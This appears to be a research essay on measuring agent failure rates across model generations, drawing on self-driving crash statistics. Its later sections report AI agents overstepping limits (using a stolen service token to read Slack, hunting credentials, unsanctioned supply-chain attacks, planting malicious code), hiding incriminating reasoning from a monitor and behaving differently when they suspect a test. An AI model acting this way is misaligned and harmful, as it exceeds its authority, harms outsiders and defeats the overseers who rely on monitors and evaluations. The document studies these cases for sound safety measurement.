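Ignoring autonomy is unfair in the opposite direction. When people check an agent's work, they deserve some of the credit for its record. A took 80% of its actions under supervision, and its users presumably caught some bad ones before they counted as failures. B's users let it do ten times as much unsupervised work. A per-task rate includes every mistake B made that nobody was there to catch, but doesn't account for the extra work it did unsupervised or the hours its users spent on something else.

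Both points have merit, but neither justifies relying on one rate. If the developer publishes the share of actions that ran without approval and the failures per task alongside the rate per unapproved action, readers can easily spot the trick. The share rises from 40% to 100% and failures per 1,000 tasks from 5 to 5.6, while the rate per unapproved action falls.

The figures still could not measure how safe B is when left alone, because autonomy depends on the whole deployment, not only on B. The model may stop to ask questions or press on, the user may approve everything or read each command, and the product sets the defaults and limits what is possible. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features that let agents work with less attention, including background sessions and schedules in Claude Code and automatic review in Codex. A bank that requires approval for every payment and a start-up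 that never requires approval can run the same model with very different levels of autonomy.

A developer who wants to attribute the difference between A and B to the model has to run both in the same product, with the same approval settings and similar users. Splitting the figures by supervision only partly controls for these differences. A fails 0.5 times per 10,000 approved actions and B 0.1 times, so B does better with approval as well as without it. But users choose which actions to leave unapproved. If B's users have learned which jobs it can safely do alone, part of its lower rate comes from their judgement.

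## Crashes per mile: matching road, place and reporting

Crash counts avoid the main weakness of disengagement counts, because a crash is counted however nervous the safety driver is. They still need a denominator, and the obvious one, miles, is fair only if both sides drove on similar roads in similar places and counted crashes the same way. Researchers took about a decade to build comparisons that come close to meeting those conditions.

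### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its rule, the Standing General Order, applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, and it did not ask companies how many miles their cars drove. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) points out that nobody can calculate crashes per mile from NHTSA's data alone.

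Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Other companies release little or nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how often their cars crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

NHTSA's file needs a lot of cleaning even to give a count of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS preprint behind that summary, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and second reports of the same crash from other companies left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that did not happen on a public road, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Two more had no usable description, which left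 736 crashes.

In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for crash reports, so the count will tend to fall from that month even if the cars drive as before.

### Autopilot and the highway

Tesla's Autopilot system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. In October 2018 Tesla reported one crash or crash-like event per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on, and compared this with a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles. This was the wrong comparison because the national average covered every kind of road, while drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than on city streets.

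The type of road can greatly affect a crash rate. As an invented example, suppose people crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. Their overall rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 crashes per million miles. Now suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety, but 90% of the miles driven with it are on highways. Its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it looks twice as safe as a human driver although it prevents no crashes.

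Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2024) adjusts Tesla's crash figures for freeway driving and driver age. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas using only their basic safety features. Adjusting for the amount of freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. Adjusting for driver age then raised Autopilot's estimated crash rate by 11%, which roughly cancelled the remaining difference.

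NHTSA itself published a figure with a different fault. When it closed its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot.

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics consultancy, sued to get the data and published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). Mileage was missing or incomplete for most of the 43,781 cars. Leaving out some of the miles driven before installation but keeping the crashes makes the "before" rate too high, so the new software appears to help. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed.

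That rise is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, because it comes from 13% of the cars and the "after" miles include those driven with Autosteer switched off. But it shows that the 40% figure depended on how NHTSA handled the gaps.

In November 2025 Tesla addressed part of the criticism by starting to publish separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable driver-assistance system. It counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The split by road type removes the largest distortion, but drivers still choose when to use the system, and a human driver still prevents some of its crashes. The national average also includes many cars much older than a typical Tesla.

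### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so avoided crashes can't be credited to a human driver in the car. They had driven 271.3 million miles this way through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for average drivers over the same distance.

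The 0.67 comes fairly directly from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. Waymo had to construct the 3.77, and most of its method is devoted to calculating that number.

Waymo starts by counting the same kind of crash for its own cars and for human drivers, one in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the vehicle, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records, which leave out parked cars and vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves out its own cars in those situations too.

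The human and robotaxi rates must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers who have each driven 100 miles hit each other, police record one crash involving two vehicles. Over their combined 200 miles, that is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles but 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has a rate of 1 per 100 miles, because its fleet's total excludes the other car's miles. Compared with the human rate of 0.5, it would look twice as dangerous, although it crashed equally often. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers. In national data for 2022, the human rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

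Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far, so it compares crash rates on surface streets only and excludes freeway crashes and miles from the human data.

Waymo then corrects for unreported crashes, using an NHTSA estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ by city, but no plausible value would reverse the result. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments because nobody has estimated how many go unreported.

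The last step adjusts for place. Waymo begins with human crash rates in the counties where it operates, then reweights them to match where in each county its cars drive:

reweighted human rate = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area).

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The city's average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, so its benchmark is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 25% higher than the city's average but 35% lower than human drivers would have with the fleet's mix of driving.

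### How much place matters

Human crash rates differ far more between cities than Waymo's do. These are injury crashes per million miles through June 2026:

| | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

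The benchmark crash rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the one in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the Phoenix benchmark would show a 66% reduction instead of 90%.

The overall figure can also change without any change in driving. If Waymo had driven all its Phoenix miles in San Francisco instead, and each city's rates had stayed the same, its rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.71 and the benchmark from 3.77 to about 5.39. Waymo could then have reported an 87% reduction.

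Some differences remain after all these steps. Crashes are more common late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. It is the right benchmark for judging how robotaxis affect today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car would be a stricter one. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, made part of that stricter comparison. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

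Whether a company looked better or worse than human drivers has depended on the benchmark used. Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco over its first million driverless miles. Its benchmark, from leased ride-hail cars, was one crash every 15,414 miles. Chen and Shladover thought that rate might be too high, partly because it could include some crashes twice. They compared Cruise and Waymo with Uber drivers in the same city and found Waymo's crash rate lower than Uber's and Cruise's higher. They considered their samples too small to settle whether the automated cars were safer.

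### An independent check

Waymo scales up the human crash count to allow for missing reports. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. The three researchers read every crash description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes. The method is subjective, but the answers fit the other evidence in the file, which mentioned the police in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases.

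Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the 82% in Waymo's own study. The two studies cover different periods and define crashes differently, but their methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

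The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher in the preprint (4% in IIHS's summary), but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower.

San Francisco is harder to explain because Waymo's benchmarks put it far above Phoenix, while the IIHS data put it far below. In the IIHS data, human drivers have 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco, about half of Phoenix's 4.63. Arizona's lower threshold for police reports, $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California, raises Phoenix's figure. But even for injury crashes, the IIHS rate for San Francisco is only 1.27. Correcting it for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, would give about 1.87, well below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71.

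Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The wider area is easier to define and leaves less room for choices that favour the company. But Waymo's benchmark more closely matches the streets its cars used, so it is better for judging whether they outperformed human drivers on the same roads.

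Estimates of human mileage can be wrong too. Between 2023 and 2024, police-reported crashes in Phoenix fell by 1%, but the crash rate rose by 22% because the government's estimate of miles driven dropped by 18%. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in the state's reporting. An analyst who looked only at the rate could have concluded that Phoenix's drivers had got worse, though the drop in estimated mileage made little difference to the researchers' overall result.

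Robotaxis also often travel with nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Crashes with an empty car injured somebody 19% of the time, compared with 45% for crashes with an occupied one. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, and those do not depend on having passengers. Empty cars therefore seem to explain only a small part of its advantage.

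### Comparing crashes when nobody publishes miles

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have. Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions from every company in NHTSA's file into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

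These shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. If a company halved its crashes of every type, the shares would stay the same. If it eliminated only single-vehicle crashes, the share of every other type would rise even though none had become more common.

Rear-end crashes can be used to estimate something like a crash rate. Each involves one striking and one struck vehicle, so across all human drivers the two counts are equal. If a car's chance of being struck depends mainly on how much it drives, the number of times others hit it from behind can stand in for miles. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. This method makes the cars look more careful than they are if their own driving, such as abrupt braking, makes other drivers more likely to hit them.

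Jang also documents ways the file can mislead. Waymo fills in the operator field for a driverless car as "None", while Cruise wrote "Remote", so selecting only "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is a misleading sign of severity because companies collect cars that can't resume driving, however light the damage. When any tow counted as severe, severe backing crashes seemed about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

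More worryingly, the language model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the points of contact indicated that it was. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and the model's answers tended to match their account even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations explain how to make these comparisons in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Its central advice is to match the crash definitions and the measure of exposure on both sides, and to account for location, road type and driving conditions. Waymo publishes an assessment of its own method against the checklist, and says work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Lin and colleagues similarly note that dividing by miles does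 not make a comparison fair if the two sets of miles differ.

The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the second form hides the size of a difference:

| | Automated system | Benchmark | Difference in miles per crash | Reduction in crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1 million miles per crash | 750,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| Second system | 500,000 miles per crash | 250,000 | 250,000 | 50% |

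Both systems go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first prevents only a quarter of the crashes and the second prevents half. Tesla reported its 2018 figures in miles per crash, and many press rankings of disengagements similarly used miles per disengagement.

Following the checklist does not make a system safe. Teoh, who helped write the checklist, notes in his IIHS study that a crash rate lower than human drivers' is not enough to call a deployment "safe".

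### Do researchers separate software versions?

Waymo's headline figures combine every driverless mile it has driven, so they are little help in judging whether a new release is better than the last. Waymo says it pools the miles because smaller groups make it harder to detect a difference, and because vehicle safety researchers often pool versions, or even manufacturers, when they want the overall effect of a technology. It judges each new release before launch with separate tests, and says it may study shorter periods as its mileage grows.

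Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for each Waymo software version from public data. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tried to include software version as a factor in crash risk. The public records of 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 contained only three version labels, and one of them covered about 99% of the crashes. Waymo's published mileage isn't divided by version either, so even perfect labels would give only a crash count for each release.

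The IIHS figures by year come closest to a comparison between generations:

| Waymo crashes per million driverless miles | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.53 | 0.96 | 37% lower |
| San Francisco | 2.44 | 1.41 | 42% lower |
| All cities | 1.75 | 1.18 | 33% lower |

The overall rate fell less than the rate in either of the two main cities because San Francisco, where Waymo crashes more often, grew from 27% to 34% of its miles. The drop may reflect better software, but each year includes many releases, and the areas Waymo serves grew. Chance could also explain a change of this size, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023.

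### What carries over to agents

An analyst comparing two generations of an agent can copy much of this method. Just as Waymo leaves out freeways, she can leave out kinds of work that only one generation has done. If generation B issues refunds and generation A never did, B's refund failures should be reported separately, because A has no refund record to compare them with.

She also has to choose between counting failures and counting the agents involved in them. Suppose A works alone, takes 100 actions and corrupts a file. B works as a pair of subagents that take 100 actions each and corrupt one file between them. Counting failures gives A a rate of 1 per 100 actions and B a rate of 0.5, while counting the agents involved gives both a rate of 1. Counting failures suits a customer who cares about corrupted files, and counting agents suits a developer who wants to know how often each agent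 is involved in a failure. She has to use the same count for both A and B.

A third choice is how long an agent remains responsible after it stops. NHTSA counts a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, while Tesla uses five seconds, so a crash that happens ten seconds after a person takes over is in NHTSA's count but not Tesla's. Similarly, when a user takes over a half-finished database change from an agent and the change fails an hour later, the analyst needs a rule for whether that failure counts against the agent, and the rule has to be the same for both generations.

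Jang's trouble with crash descriptions is another reason to check what an agent changed, instead of having a model judge failures from the agent's own account.

Unlike outsiders studying Waymo, agent developers can usually record which model took each action, so they can calculate exposure and failures separately for each generation.

Agents have no equivalent of the mile. A mile of a given street is the same distance whether a person, last year's software or this year's software is driving. An agent's action or task has no fixed size, and a new model can change the typical size by working differently. Researchers can count a car's miles first and adjust for road and place afterwards, but for agents they have to match the work as part of defining the unit.

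Place is also harder to define for agents than for cars. Waymo can assign every mile to an area on a map, and those areas mean the same thing to everyone. For agents, the closest equivalent is the kind of work, such as editing a test file or changing a live payment system. Someone has to invent those categories, and a person or a model has to sort each task into one.

Agents seldom have a human benchmark. Police and highway agencies have recorded crashes and miles for decades, but few employers know how many routine tasks their staff complete, let alone how often staff make errors such as deleting the wrong database table. This makes it hard to say whether agents are safer than people. It matters less when comparing two generations of agents, because the old model can serve as the benchmark.

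Human drivers share the road with Waymo's cars, so the human benchmark also rises if traffic gets worse. But an old model's record stops changing once everyone has switched to the new model, so it doesn't show how the old model would have handled this month's work. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old model on a random share of tasks for a few weeks after the release.

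## Adjusting agent failure rates for longer and riskier work

An analyst with the logs of both generations can match tasks by length and risk herself. She groups each generation's tasks on those two measures, compares failure rates within each group, and then averages the rates using the same group weights for both generations.

### Splitting by length

In the running example, A and B each handled 100,000 tasks, and B failed 2.5 times as often per task. Suppose the tasks divide into short and long ones like this:

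| | Generation A | Generation B | B's failure rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90,000 tasks of 10 actions, 90 failures (0.10%) | 50,000 tasks of 10 actions, 25 failures (0.05%) | 50% lower |
| Long tasks | 10,000 tasks of 110 actions, 110 failures (1.10%) | 50,000 tasks of 190 actions, 475 failures (0.95%) | 14% lower |
| All tasks | 200 failures (0.20%) | 500 failures (0.50%) | 2.5 times as high |

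B has a lower failure rate than A on both short and long tasks but a higher one overall, because long tasks fail more often and make up 50% of B's work, compared with 10% of A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The same reversal occurs in real data. In 1986 Charig and colleagues compared open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive procedure. Open surgery succeeded more often on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because surgeons had used it mostly on large stones.

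### Giving both generations the same mix

Group rates are enough for a customer who knows which group her task belongs to. Anyone who wants a single figure needs *standardization*, which recomputes both failure rates as if both generations had received the same work mix:

standardized rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the chosen mix × failure rate in the group).

Waymo does much the same when it reweights human crash rates to the places where its cars drive. The analyst can use either generation's mix:

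| Work mix | A's rate | B's rate | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix (90% short, 10% long) | 0.20% | 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.95% = 0.14% | 30% lower |
| B's mix (50% short, 50% long) | 0.5 × 0.10% + 0.5 × 1.10% = 0.60% | 0.50% | 17% lower |

A's mix of work suits a customer who will keep giving agents the same work, while B's suits someone asking how many failures the new model prevented on the work people now hand over. That work would have produced 600 failures at A's rates, but B produced 500. Epidemiologists make the same kind of comparison when they divide the deaths in a town by the number expected from national death rates.

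The two comparisons disagree because B's advantage is large on short tasks and small on long ones. Each comparison averages the two advantages, weighting each group by the failures A would have in it. On A's mix, short tasks account for 90 of A's 200 failures, so B's 50% advantage on them gets 45% of the weight. On B's mix, they account for only 50 of A's 600 expected failures, so it gets about 8%. The result would change again with another mix. Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions of use are part of a claim about a system, and a standardized rate has little meaning unless the developer publishes the mix behind it. If the developer also publishes the failure rate for each group, customers can apply their own mix.

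Neither figure matches the difference per action. B fails 5 times per 100,000 actions and A 10 times, on short and long tasks alike, so B's rate per action is half of A's. Standardization equalizes the number of long tasks but not their length, so it doesn't adjust for the fact that B's long tasks average 190 actions and A's average 110.

Finer groups can correct this. Suppose B's long tasks were really of two lengths:

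| Actions per task | Generation A | Generation B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 failures in 90,000 tasks (0.10%) | 25 in 50,000 (0.05%) |
| 110 | 110 in 10,000 (1.10%) | 165 in 30,000 (0.55%) |
| 310 | no tasks | 310 in 20,000 (1.55%) |

B now fails half as often as A at both task lengths they share, so B's failure rate is half of A's on any given mix of those two lengths.

### Work the old model never did

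The table has no rate for A on the 310-action tasks in its last row. These tasks are 20% of B's work but produce 62% of its failures. A developer who announced that B fails half as often as A would be right about the shared work but would leave out most of the failures B's users experienced. The analyst should report the comparison on shared work, the share of B's tasks and failures outside it, and B's failure rate on those tasks, here 1.55%.

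She could estimate that A, at 10 failures per 100,000 actions, would fail at about 3.1% of the 310-action tasks, twice as often as B. But nobody has seen A attempt one, and it might do much worse if, for example, it loses track of its instructions after 200 actions. Running A on a sample of these tasks in a test environment would give better evidence than extrapolating from its failure rate per action.

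For some new work, the new model should be compared with human workers instead of the old model. If people never let A issue refunds because they did not trust it, the alternative to B is an employee, so a customer needs to know how often employees get refunds wrong.

### Which features to split by

Real models take different numbers of actions to do the same work, but the tables so far use the same number for both. When the numbers differ, sorting tasks by how many actions an agent took can make the better model look worse.

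Suppose an old model and a new model get the same 10,000 tasks, which take about ten actions when all goes well. The old model gets stuck on 1,000 of them, takes at least 50 actions on each, and fails 100. The new model gets stuck on 200 and fails 40. The overall failure rate is 1% for the old model and 0.4% for the new one. But if the analyst compares only the long runs, the old model fails 10% of them and the new model fails 20%. This happens because the new model no longer gets stuck on the easier of those 1,000 tasks, so its long runs include only the hardest ones.

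The analyst should split tasks by features fixed before the agent started, such as the wording of the request, the kind of system involved, the agent's tools and permissions, and the time a skilled person would need. If a model labels the tasks, it should receive only the request and the setting.

Risk is one of these features. In a separate example, two models each handle 10,000 tasks of equal length. The old model does 9,000 on test copies, with 90 failures (1%), and 1,000 on live systems, with 20 failures (2%). The new model does 5,000 on test copies, with 20 failures (0.4%), and 5,000 on live systems, with 35 failures (0.7%). If tasks are matched only on length, the new model's failure rate is 50% lower than the old one's, but if they are also matched on risk, it is 60% lower on test copies and 65% lower on live systems.

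Each new split can also introduce its own distortion. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, and leaving out empty cars raised that share to 44%. But an occupied car is on a paid trip, which may differ in route, time of day and speed from an empty car's trip to its next pick-up. Jang reports results with and without empty cars.

Splitting the tasks into groups cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Users may give the new model jobs that the old one failed at, so that its tasks are harder than they look in the log. The adjusted rates would then understate the new model's advantage. They could also overstate it, for instance if a company stopped giving agents its most delicate work after an accident with the old model.

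### Regression with an offset

Splitting by several features at once soon leaves too little in each group. Five lengths, four levels of risk and five kinds of work make 100 groups, and A's 200 failures would average two in each. Analysts therefore fit a single formula to all the groups. The usual choice for counts is Poisson regression:

log(expected failures) = log(tasks) + *a* + *b* × new + *c* × log(length) + *d* × risk.

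Each row of data is one group of tasks from one generation. "New" is 1 for generation B and 0 for A, length is the average number of actions per task, and risk could be 1 for live systems and 0 for test copies. The software finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the failure counts. The log(tasks) term, called the *offset*, has a fixed multiplier of 1, so doubling the number of tasks of the same kind doubles the expected failures.

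The analyst wants e^*b*, which is B's failure rate divided by A's on work of the same length and risk. With risk left out, the formula fits all the groups in the running example exactly with *c* = 1 and e^*b* = 0.5. Because the regression uses each group's actual length, it recovers the halving that standardizing over two broad groups missed.

The value of *c* describes how failures grow with task length. Setting it to 0 amounts to dividing failures by tasks, and setting it to 1 amounts to dividing by actions. An analyst with only one average for each generation has to assume one of these values, but she can estimate *c* if she has data on tasks of several lengths from each generation.

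If she uses log(actions) as the offset instead of log(tasks), the estimate of *c* drops by exactly 1 and *b* stays the same. So once length is in the formula, the choice between tasks and actions doesn't affect the comparison.

The formula above assumes that B has the same proportional advantage at every length. If B were better on short tasks and worse on long ones, *b* would combine the two into a figure that is accurate for neither. Adding a term for new × log(length) lets the advantage vary with length. The formula also gives a failure rate for A on 310-action tasks, which A never attempted, and the printed results don't show that this figure is a guess. She should check which groups contain work from both generations before she trusts the results.

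### Replaying the same tasks

A developer can avoid much of this by giving both models identical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had both models generate that turn again. Another model simulated the tool responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

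A monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

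Both models did the same tasks, so a difference in work mix cannot explain the result, but a difference in detection might. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught every severe act by Sol but only 47% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true rate of severe acts. A detection gap that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it instructed the model to evade, but a smaller gap would still make the true reduction less than 53%.

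Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those cases excluded, the drop was similar, at 57%. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, an increase hidden by the fall in total misbehaviour.

OpenAI's earlier paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how inaccurate a replay can become when the work changes. GPT-5.4 generated replies to conversations from its own period and from GPT-5.2's, so any difference in misbehaviour rates came from what people were asking. In the worst category, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. The largest error came from the simulation itself, which predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2.

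Those conversations came from ChatGPT, and the study excluded Codex and API traffic from that analysis. Work given to agents may shift more between model generations than chat does. The researchers also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Replays are harder when agents use tools. The researchers tested their simulated tools on about 120,000 Codex runs by asking a model to pick the real run from a pair. The model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For Astra's replays, the figure was 42.6%.

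*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank screens its customer service agents in simulation before customers use them. The simulation runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls. But any tool that changes something returns an invented response, so its side effects remain untested. This is a large omission for an analyst who cares most about irreversible actions.

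A replay also stops where the user would have replied. OpenAI's version covers a single turn, so it cannot show whether the user would have caught a mistake or made it worse. Its conversations come from users of earlier models, so it omits work that people will hand over only once the new model is released. The developer can then run the old model on the new model's tasks. In the running example, that would supply the missing figure for A on 310-action tasks.

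### When fixed tests disagree

How two models' failure rates compare can depend on which work both are given. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would attack outsiders to reach its target in simulated hacking challenges, by planting malicious code in open-source software. In these challenges, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, which were run five times each with OpenAI's protective classifiers switched off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

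OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour found the opposite. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Both organisations switched off the cyber safeguards and used hard hacking tasks, but the forbidden target was part of the test equipment in OpenAI's test and belonged to strangers on a simulated internet in the other.

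Wording affected the attack rate as much as the choice of model did. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49. The rate fell more than sixfold, whereas Astra's and Sol's rates differed less than fivefold in the main test.

The attack rate also changed between versions of the test. Astra's system card reports an earlier run by AISI in which the model attacked in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic after that run, and the two figures may not count exactly the same acts. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra would attack when working for customers, because AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

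A broader AISI test of rule-breaking in hacking tasks shows almost no trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. Depending on which of these tests an analyst used to represent all of an agent's work, they could report that OpenAI's models were getting better, getting worse or not changing.

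Newer models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a real incident from July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software during an AISI evaluation. They put other models in the same position. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this is partly because it reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its behaviour. They left Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the result.

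A model can also suspect that a real setting is simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described its real victims as simulated and attacked them anyway, so an analyst can't dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model had guessed it was in one.

### Assigning models at random

The most direct way to hold real work fixed is to assign tasks to models at random. After launching B, the developer could send a random tenth of incoming tasks to A for a month, assigning each task once the user has submitted it and not showing the user which model got it. Both models would then receive the same mix of tasks, including features that nobody thought to record.

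In the running example, A would get about 10,000 of the next 100,000 tasks, roughly half of them long. If A kept failing at its old rate per action, it would fail about 100 times, or on 1% of its tasks. B would fail about 450 times in 90,000 tasks, or 0.5%. Comparing failures per task would be enough to see that B fails half as often, without grouping tasks or using formulas, and the comparison would include the 310-action tasks that A had never been given before.

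The developer has to count each failure against the model randomly assigned to the task, even if the user gives up and starts again with the other one. Otherwise the hardest tasks assigned to model A would move to model B partway through. When tasks share files, the developer should randomly assign whole projects instead of single tasks, because damage that A leaves in a codebase could make B fail the next day.

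Running both models in the same weeks matters because failure rates drift even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next, although for the categories that changed most, the release made the bigger difference. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models probably explain part of the drift. A before-and-after comparison would attribute this drift to the new model.

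In this example, random assignment causes about 50 failures that B would have avoided. Few hospitals or banks would agree to have their riskiest work randomly assigned to the weaker model, and if the developer exempts that work, the result doesn't apply to it. The old model may also be at a disadvantage if engineers have since tuned the product's prompts and tools for the new one.

### Whether to adjust at all

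All of these methods remove the effect of changed work on the failure rate, which makes sense if the work changed for reasons unrelated to model B. But people may hand over longer and riskier jobs because B is better, in which case adjustment removes part of the effect of releasing B.

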